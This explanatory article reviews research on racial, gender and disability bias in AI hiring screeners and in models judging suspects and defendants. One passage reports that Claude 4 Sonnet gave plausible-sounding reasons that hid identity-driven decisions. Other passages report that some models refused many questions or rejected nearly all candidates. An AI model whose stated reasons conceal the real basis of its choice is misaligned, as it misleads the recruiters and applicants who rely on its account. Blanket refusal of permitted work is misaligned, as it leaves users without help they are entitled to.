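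Lin has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its headquarters there. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age. The hearing on whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, thousands of people would have to pursue their claims individually, each seeing only their own results, although any bias would show up only in totals across applicants.

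Federal regulators are unlikely to fill the gap. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley, but according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) it had never brought a case over an employer's use of AI. In September 2025, following an order from President Trump, the agency told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations. Disparate impact remains illegal, as Maatman and colleagues stress, and applicants can still sue.

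### The case for screening tools

Human recruiters are biased and inconsistent too, and several studies have found that software chose better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The people they hired afterwards stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule the test, but the more often a manager did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave. If managers had mostly been acting on useful impressions that the test missed, the people they made exceptions for should have stayed longer.

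In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) reports a field experiment in hiring for white-collar jobs. Candidates chosen by the model were 14% more likely to pass an interview and receive an offer than those chosen by people. Cowgill also explains when a model can avoid the biases in its training data. If recruiters are inconsistent, some people from a disfavoured group pass the screening, and their later success shows that the recruiters were wrong about them. If recruiters always reject the group, the data contain no such evidence and the model repeats the bias.

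An employer can create that evidence on purpose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes a résumé screener that raises an applicant's score when its estimate is uncertain. Suppose the model gives one applicant a 12% chance of success, based on thousands of similar people, and another a 10% chance, based on a few dozen. The second applicant's true chance could easily be 5% or 15%. An ordinary screener would pick the first applicant, but this one may pick the second because the company would learn more. On data from a large American company, it chose a more diverse group of candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had chosen. An ordinary model also raised the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The study measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, so it can't show who would have done the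 job best.

These results make a good case for some screening tools, particularly those that employers train on outcomes and check against them. They don't justify the kind of model Amazon built, and they provide little evidence about a commercial product whose test results are secret.

### Whose feedback?

Some methods developers use on chatbots would have helped Amazon. A tester could have submitted the same résumé twice, once with "women's chess club captain" and once with "chess club captain", and seen the penalty. The preference for "executed" would have been harder to catch, because a tester has to suspect a word before swapping it. Written principles would not have helped with these models, but employers can give such principles to the language models that now read some résumés.

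Training on recruiters' comparisons of candidates would probably have failed, because the recruiters' preferences would still have entered the model, this time through the comparisons. Suppose recruiters prefer a man's file to an equally good woman's 60% of the time. The formula that turns rankings into rewards then scores the man's file about 0.4 higher, and a system that always picks the higher score picks the man every time. Senior managers could supply the feedback instead, and they might care more about how long people stay and how well they work, but they see only the people the company hired.

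Applicants can comment on the screening criteria. They can say whether a career gap should count against anyone, or point out that the software missed a skill because they called it by another name. They have too much at stake to rank themselves against their rivals, and they haven't seen the rivals' files. But because feedback on the criteria doesn't depend on who the candidates are, an employer could collect it before anyone applies, including from people it has turned down.

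The employer would still pay for the tool, so the employer is the principal and the applicant is only a third party. Lin's ruling strengthens the applicant's position because an agent that takes over an employer's hiring also takes on the employer's duty not to discriminate. The agent can't defend itself by showing that it did what the employer wanted.

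## Chatbots as résumé screeners: what alignment training changes

Unlike Amazon's recruiting models, a chatbot can be told in plain language not to discriminate, and its alignment training has usually aimed to prevent discrimination too. A recruiter might therefore expect it to judge a résumé more fairly than software trained on old hiring records would.

Researchers check this with paired tests, which compare a model's answers to files that differ only in the person's name, race or sex.

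### Anthropic's test of Claude 2.0

Anthropic ran an early and unusually broad discrimination test on its own model, Claude 2.0. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to offer someone a job, approve a loan or grant parole. A "yes" always favored the person. The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, for 9,450 versions in total, and recorded the probability that Claude would answer yes to each.

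The gaps were measured in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the model says yes. A 50% chance has log odds of 0, and adding 1 raises the chance to 73%. Log odds can reveal a preference that seems to vanish in percentages because the model says yes to almost everybody.

Claude 2.0 was more likely to decide in favor of women, non-binary people and people of other races than a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to decide in favor of older people. The race gaps were smaller when the model had to infer race from a name. Simple instructions greatly reduced all these gaps, such as telling the model that considering protected characteristics was illegal, or asking it to decide as if they had been removed from the profile. With the best instructions, the average gap fell to about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%. The answers still correlated at about 0.92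 with the original ones, so the model had not narrowed the gaps by giving everyone the same answer.

Tamkin and colleagues did not think good results on their test were enough to justify using a model for such decisions. They used paragraph-long descriptions instead of full résumés, and did not study how a model's advice affects the person who reads it. They could only guess why Claude favoured some groups, suggesting that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the median American voter, or that training against racism and sexism may have generalised too far.

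### Company details and a stricter rule

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated this kind of test with 111 résumés from IT workers. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In the simple version, four models with publicly available weights recommended interviews at rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points between races.

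Karvonen and Marks then added details a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for one of the four models, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) The largest gaps were about 12 points, and they always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

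Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds, which might have contributed to the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, the gaps stayed about the same size.

Part of the increase in the gap comes from the lower approval rate. Mistral approved 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, and a preference can change more decisions when more of them are close. A preference that produces a 2-point gap at an approval rate of 87% would produce a gap of about 4 points at 40% if it stayed the same in log odds. The actual gap was 11 points, so the added details seem to have strengthened the preference as well. The cause makes little difference to applicants. Employers use screening software when they have many more applicants than interviews, which is when even a constant preference does more harm.

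The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex as a reason, either in a keyword search or in a review by GPT-4o. They also found none when they looked at 63 résumés for which changing only the applicant's identity changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. In one pair, the model read the same résumé, with about 20 years of military IT work, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended Williams for an interview, explaining that the experience, engineering degree and leadership outweighed the formatting flaws. It rejected Baker, citing the outdated format, the government background and the lack of work at modern technology companies. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

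### Editing what the model has inferred

Karvonen and Marks doubt that any instruction can hold up across every prompt an employer might write, so they tried changing the model's internal calculations instead. As a language model reads, each layer of its network turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these lists, so that moving along the direction makes the concept stronger or weaker. The edit works as follows, with race as the example:

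1. Run the model on short texts, taken from Tamkin and colleagues' data, about Black and white people. At each layer, average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
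4. When the model reads a new résumé, move every activation v along u until it lies at the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction u. If the two group averages lie at 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, so an activation at 2.7 moves back by 0.7 and one at 1.2 moves forward by 0.8. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer and every word. A simpler method, moving activations to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

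After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also worked on the indirect clues that remain after someone deletes the obvious words from a file. Karvonen and Marks tested résumés without names that listed an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, where Derek Mobley studied, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap too, although the researchers had found the direction using texts unrelated to colleges.

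Most models lost little general ability after the edit. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The changes in approval rates are more worrying. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B approved 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67% after it, while Mistral's rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by raising the disadvantaged half would lift the average by only 6 points, and closing a gender gap of the same size would add another 6. Together that is less than Gemma's 13.5-point rise, so the edit probably changed something else about how it judged candidates.

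The method also requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models. An employer using GPT-4o or Claude would depend on the developer to apply it.

### Base models and aligned models

Neither study could show whether alignment training caused the preferences, because both tested only finished chatbots. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten aligned models with the base models they were built from. Their full sample has 29 models, 20 aligned and 9 base.

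They created 100 fictional candidates for each of 177 American occupations, using public data on the education, experience and skills each job requires. Every résumé came in eight versions, with a block of text stating the person's sex, race and whether they reported a disability. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates for a job. The two differed in qualifications as well as identity, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

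ln(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)

When forced to pick between a woman and an otherwise identical man, aligned models chose the woman 13% more often, or about 53 times in 100. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, or about 52 times in 100, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others, or about 48 times in 100. All 20 aligned models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Results for disability varied more, with some models favouring disabled candidates, but the average showed a clear penalty.

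The disability penalty was larger for people with no work history. From the regression, I calculate a penalty of about 11% for them, compared with 7% for candidates with some experience. The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people.

### Does alignment training amplify bias?

From the ten matched pairs, Wang and colleagues conclude that alignment training raised the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large, but they are measured from very small effects in the base models, which chose almost at random and gave little weight to qualifications. Alignment training also raised the weights on qualifications, by 235% to 352%. The table gives the weights in the ten pairs.

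| | Base models | Aligned models | Aligned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Better general skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Better grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
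| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

A general rise like this can happen without any change in preferences. If a recruiter tosses a coin for three out of four decisions and reads the files for the rest, each of the recruiter's preferences, including any prejudice, will appear at about a quarter of its real strength. If the recruiter then starts reading every file, all the measured effects will roughly quadruple.

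On average, the five qualification weights in the table rose to 3.9 times their original size. If the demographic effects had grown by the same factor, the advantage would have been 0.101 for women and 0.074 for Black candidates, but the actual figures were 0.126 and 0.096. The general rise therefore accounts for about three quarters of the increase for women and 70% of the increase for Black candidates. Using the smallest or largest rise in a qualification instead of the average puts the remaining share of the increase between 11% and 40% for women and between 15% and 43% for Black candidates.

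The disability penalty reached only 0.087 after alignment training, below the 0.136 it would have reached if it had grown as fast as the qualification weights. Having a disability hurt a candidate as much as losing 1.6 years of education in base models and 0.9 years in aligned models. Being a woman helped as much as 1.2 extra years of education before alignment training and 1.3 after it, while being Black helped as much as 0.9 extra years before and 1.0 after.

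The base effects are also too small to measure precisely. Sampling error in the base figure alone means the multiple for women could be anywhere from about 3.7 to 7.5, a range that includes most of the multiples for qualifications. The data therefore give only weak evidence that alignment training increased the weight on sex or race more than the weight on everything else.

"Amplifies" is still accurate in one sense. A disabled applicant loses to an equally qualified rival more often under an aligned model than under a base model, even though the aligned model also gives more weight to grades. But no employer would use the base model, because its choices are nearly random. The comparison also treats alignment training as a single thing, when it teaches a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm. Learning to follow instructions could explain most of the general rise. Finding out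 what the rest of the training does would require training the same base model with and without the material on discrimination.

### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compare their models with human employers, using a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent out fictitious applications between 2005 and 2020. Employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. Disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more. When Wang and colleagues average their aligned models in a comparable way, the models favour Black candidates by 9% and women by 13%, and penalise disabled candidates by 6%.

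These figures come from quite different tasks, so they don't show that replacing a typical recruiter with a chatbot would greatly help disabled applicants. Employers in the experiments could respond to both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. Most employers had to infer race from a name, while the models read it in a labelled block. The choice of benchmark also matters. In a large study of Fortune 500 companies that Wang and colleagues cite as a check, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer responses.

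Human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, so an applicant rejected by one may be treated fairly by the next. If many employers use models with the same bias, applying elsewhere helps less.

### Where the preferences may come from

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, a family of models from the research institute AI2 and the only one in their sample whose data is fully public. Disability came up in 4.6% of the 110,295 safety examples in one of its alignment datasets, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger in examples arguing that a group deserves equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

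The activations fit this account. Wang and colleagues changed one candidate's label, for instance to "disabled", and measured how much this pushed the model towards choosing that person. At the last layer of the largest Olmo model, alignment training raised this push by 0.27 for women and 0.44 for Black candidates, and lowered it by 0.08 for disabled candidates.

This gives some support to Tamkin and colleagues' guess that training against prejudice can generalise into a preference, but it doesn't establish that missing examples caused the disability penalty. Having fewer examples would explain a weaker advantage better than it explains a penalty, and the base models already penalised disabled candidates before they saw this data. Retraining the model with added examples about disability would test this directly.

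### Different questions, different biases

The preference for Black and female candidates doesn't appear in every task. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 treated groups almost equally on Tamkin and colleagues' 70 questions. They then had it write short profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Both candidates were recommended for a job, which may be why training against open discrimination did not prevent this.

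Pay is another exception. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model's estimates were higher for men on average, by 1% to 2.8%. The versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised some models' estimates. An employer could therefore use a model that shortlists more women and then suggests paying them less.

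Some biases have nothing to do with protected attributes. In simulations for *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a model chose four of ten applicants from summaries of their résumés. It shortlisted applicants more often when it had written their summaries than when they had written their own. A paired test on race or sex would miss this bias, and an applicant could benefit from it by using the same chatbot as the employer.

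### Newer models

The direction of the bias has also changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real job postings. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, recommended white candidates for a phone screen 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates, and men 1.9 points more often than women. No model released from 2024 onwards showed a statistically significant preference for white or male candidates. Most favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, and women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

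Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the bias in the original text and then became more balanced. They may be right, but the early part of their account rests on one model. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5-turbo on human feedback too, and Claude 2.0, from the same year, leaned the other way in Anthropic's test. The content of alignment training probably matters more than whether developers do it at all.

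GPT-5.4-mini's clean result comes from a short prompt without a company culture page or top-10% rule, and with the model's reasoning switched off. Karvonen and Marks found that older models could also look fair under such conditions. Testing newer models with the details they added to the prompt would be more useful than another simple audit.

Evidence from two models newer than GPT-5.4-mini suggests that the screening procedure affects who advances, but doesn't show that it affects groups differently. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 constructed pairs of a résumé and a job. In one procedure, the model judged each pair once. In the other, one AI agent represented the employer and another the candidate, and they exchanged evidence before deciding. Of 191 borderline pairs, GPT-5.5 advanced 4.5% with the first procedure and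 26.2% with the second. The second procedure also rejected some applications that the first had accepted. The results of auditing a model under one procedure may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior under another.

Recent models still show stereotypes. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, gave agents running on GPT-5.4 fictional identities and found 506 everyday situations in which the agents' choices differed by assigned race, gender or politics. The agents were playing members of these groups rather than judging them, and the researchers had searched for situations that produced differences, so the number doesn't measure how often a recruiter would encounter the problem.

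### Do recruiters correct the model?

Most employers keep a person in the process. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey that found 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. To test how much protection human review offers, Wilson and colleagues gave 528 Americans four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants saw either no advice or recommendations that the researchers had made to look like an AI's.

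Without advice, participants choosing for high-status jobs picked mostly white candidates 49% of the time, about what chance would give. That rose to 90% when the supposed AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With milder bias, close to what the researchers had measured in real models, the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs in 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

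These figures probably overstate what would happen in a real office. The good candidates were equally qualified, so participants could use the advice to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. They were also recruited online and were not professional recruiters, although those with some hiring experience did no better. The Dane County judge, who had real cases and other information, moved much less towards the risk tool's recommendations.

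Still, ties are common in hiring, and a model's small preference has most of its effect there. In Wang and colleagues' data, an aligned model chose the woman over an equally qualified man 53% of the time. A recruiter who checks whether each recommended person is qualified will find that they are and have no reason to overrule the model.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching, and the more they deliberated, the fairer the lists were. This suggests letting recruiters form a view before they see a model's recommendation, though an employer with thousands of applications would save less time that way.

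### AI interviews

The strongest field evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from a study that used AI to gather information for people to judge. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The applicants were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

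Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. The people hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel found from the transcripts that the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more job-relevant information. Human interviewers vary in what they ask, which makes their candidates harder to compare.

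eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. But nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

In another pair of experiments, on technical hiring, *Better Together* (2025) reports that finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The gain in predicting who would pass was largest for junior candidates. Their résumés contain the least information, so a résumé screener has to rely most on other clues to judge them. An interview gives applicants a chance to explain a short work history or a two-year gap.

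## Chatbots judging suspects and defendants

Most of the hiring tests gave the model a label or a name that revealed a candidate's race. A suspect's way of speaking can also reveal race, even if their statement never mentions it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models judged people more harshly for speaking a Black American dialect, and that training on human feedback had not changed this.

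### One message in two dialects

African American English has its own grammar. For example, "be" can mark something that happens regularly, as in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Hofmann and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English, and put both versions into prompts such as "a person who says this tends to be". They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects. No prompt mentioned race. For each word x that might come next, they calculated a score from the paired tweets:

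q(x) = average of ln(P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version))

If a model gives "lazy" a 2% chance after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word with the dialect.

When the words were occupations, the models linked the dialect with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest associations with it, while psychologist, professor and economist had some of the weakest.

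Hofmann and colleagues then set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. In the first, the charge was an unspecified crime, and the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In the second, the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The researchers had corrected for how likely each model was to choose each outcome without any tweet, so the rates are useful only for comparing the two dialects.

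These are averages over several models, and ten of the twelve versions tested were small, older models trained without human feedback. But the conviction gap appeared in every model family that could do the task, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, and the researchers left out all other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. In a real case with fingerprints and witnesses, dialect would probably matter less.

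People have this prejudice too. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English than when he used standard English.

### What human feedback changed

The researchers studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They asked each model about Black people directly, then tested it with the tweets. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the five adjectives most strongly associated with each prompt.

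| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names Black people | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Prompt contains the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the rating of the adjectives for the named group rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The rating for the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

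Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. It does so by making the overt ones more favorable. They found no significant change in the strength of the covert ones, so this comparison doesn't show that feedback made the models more prejudiced against the dialect. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

They suggest this is because developers know about open racism and train against it, but common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Feedback may even teach models to treat them unequally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models often scored texts in African American language lower than they should have.

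### Reading "black" as a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked for a cause inside Llama 3, whose base and aligned versions are both public. They tested the 70-billion-parameter versions in two ways. They asked the model directly how far it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". They also gave it an association task, in which it paired the words "black" and "white" with words such as these. An unbiased model would score 0% on the direct questions, by rejecting the statements, and 50% on the association task, by pairing words at random.

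Alignment training cut biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised biased pairings on the association task from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Some of that rise may only mean that the aligned model answers less randomly. In log odds, the association grew about fourfold, from 0.58 to 2.36. When Wang and colleagues compared base and aligned models as recruiters, the weights on qualifications grew by a similar factor on average. But less random answers can't explain the result when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake. The aligned model's biased pairings fell to 38.5%, so it went against the stereotype more often than it followed it.

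When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model treats an unexplained "black" as a colour, and that its training against racial stereotypes therefore has no effect on the answer.

They tested this in the activations of a smaller Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from an association task into a new prompt about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this shifted the answer towards "colour" by about 19 percentage points relative to "race". Activations copied from names shifted it towards "race" by about 35 points. In the base model, neither answer gained much.

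The researchers then tested whether changing how the model represented the two words would reduce the bias. They replaced the words' activations with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over half of the way to 50%. Editing the early layers reduced the bias most, and editing the late layers had almost no effect.

Further training on 431 examples reduced the rate to 42.4%. This effect was larger, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation because the model may have learned to be cautious about race as well as to read the words differently. One of the example answers says that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias.

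The smaller model also fits the theory less well than the larger one. It gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the larger model, so its safeguards were weak even when the question was openly about the words' associations. Sun and colleagues did not try the interventions on the larger model.

A word-association task also can't show how a model would decide a case, because it includes no suspect or evidence. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect the colour's negative meanings in English, as in "blackmail", rather than a judgment about Black people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a sensible standard for text that the public will read, but a case file usually makes clear whether "black" refers to a person's race or an object's colour.

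### Stated race and inferred race

These findings seem to conflict with the hiring tests, where most aligned models slightly favoured Black applicants. Much of the difference probably comes from how the text indicates a person's race. A label or a name makes race easy to recognise, and developers have trained models to avoid open prejudice. Dialect also indicates race, but the training seems to have left negative associations with the dialect in place.

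The indirectness of the clue can't be the whole explanation, because the models Karvonen and Marks tested also favoured applicants whose race was indicated only by a historically Black college. Unlike a college, a dialect is also something many people take for bad English and a sign of poor education. Hofmann and colleagues tried to separate this from race by testing Appalachian English and texts with errors. They concluded that a general dislike of dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

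The size of the bias also depends on whether the model judges texts separately or together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested this by having models rate the people who wrote matching tweets, and found more bias when the tweets were shown side by side. An officer or recruiter who asks a model to compare two people may therefore get a more biased answer than one who asks about each person separately.

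Haq and Saldías found a similar split between stated and implied identity when models answer users' requests. They collected more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to short writing tasks about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. When the request imitated African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were less sanitised. The researchers wrote the imitation with a language model's help, and it begins "Yo, I'ma need some help", so the results may not hold for real speakers. They still suggest that safeguards respond more to explicit labels than to dialect.

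*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found that when race was stated, models recommended denying more loans to Black applicants than to otherwise identical white ones.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue in a July 2026 commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while a biased association still drives its decisions. This fits the dialect results well but the hiring tests less well, because in those tests the aligned models' decisions also favoured Black applicants. The commentary also calls for independent audits that use indirect measures of bias. For a police force, that would mean testing a model by changing the dialect of a statement as well as the name at the top.

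### No crime, but call the police

Chatbots can also judge images, and race may affect these judgments through the surroundings shown. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested three models on 928 Amazon Ring doorbell videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had posted publicly in 2019. Each video showed one person, and human annotators judged that 39.4% of the videos showed a theft or a break-in.

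The researchers gave the models up to ten frames from each video and no information about the neighbourhood. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times.

| Share answering yes | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a crime happening? | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Should the police be called? | 20% | 46% | 44% |
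| The same, videos with no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| The same, crime in a mostly white area | 35.3% | 64.7% | 47.9% |
| The same, crime in an area less than half white | 42.4% | 51.8% | about 45% |

GPT-4 refused to answer 81% of the questions about calling the police, and the table leaves those refusals out. GPT-4's difference between neighbourhoods could be due to chance, but Gemini's is too large to be explained that way.

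The people in the no-crime videos were waiting at a door, leaving it or talking to a resident. None of them was doing something like looking into a stranger's parked car, which can make advising a call reasonable even when no crime is happening. Claude hardly distinguished these people from criminals. Other things being equal, it was about 26 percentage points less likely to advise calling the police about a vehicle break-in than about someone waiting at a door.

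The effect of the neighbourhood is less clear. Jain and colleagues used a regression to control for the activity, the time of day, the person's sex and skin tone, and other features of the area. In areas where the white share was 50 points higher, the rate of police recommendations was about 16 points lower for GPT-4 and 8 points lower for Gemini. Claude showed no significant effect. But in videos that showed an actual crime, Gemini advised calling the police more often in mostly white areas, so the direction of its bias depends on which videos one compares.

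No model was significantly more likely to advise calling the police about someone with darker skin. The researchers suspect that developers have paid particular attention to skin tone in image models. Testers can't easily change how white a street looks without also changing how rich it looks, whereas they can swap a name on a résumé.

The models' advice would cause more trouble with ordinary doorbell footage than with these videos, because crime is much rarer in ordinary footage. Suppose one visit in 1,000 involves a crime. At Gemini's rates, a homeowner would get about 385 recommendations to call the police for every 1,000 visits, with about a 60% chance that one of them concerned the crime. The actual number of recommendations might be lower, since residents tend to post videos that already look suspicious to them.

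In one video, a person was waiting for a resident to answer the door. GPT-4 recommended calling the police as a precaution. The visitor may then have to explain himself to an officer, even if the call seems harmless to the homeowner who asked. All three models are long out of date, so their rates are weak evidence about current products. The two questions would still be a useful test for newer models.

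### Predicting new arrests

Researchers have also used language models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, as COMPAS does. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), early models were about as inaccurate and racially biased as COMPAS, or worse. In the largest model, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.5 times that for white defendants when the prompt left out race, and 2.21 times when it included race.

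Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, tested three later instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo) on 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. Dressel and Farid had earlier paid online workers to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, based on a short description of their age, sex, charge and record. The models received the same descriptions and question.

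About 48% of the defendants were arrested again, and all three models predicted a higher rate. The overestimate was largest for Hispanic defendants. On average, the models were less accurate than COMPAS by under 2 percentage points, although nobody seems to have trained them for this task.

Their answers matched the online workers' majority votes 83% to 87% of the time, but matched COMPAS only 60% to 67% of the time. The workers were untrained, guessed from a few lines of text, and did no better than COMPAS, so agreement with them is weak evidence of alignment.

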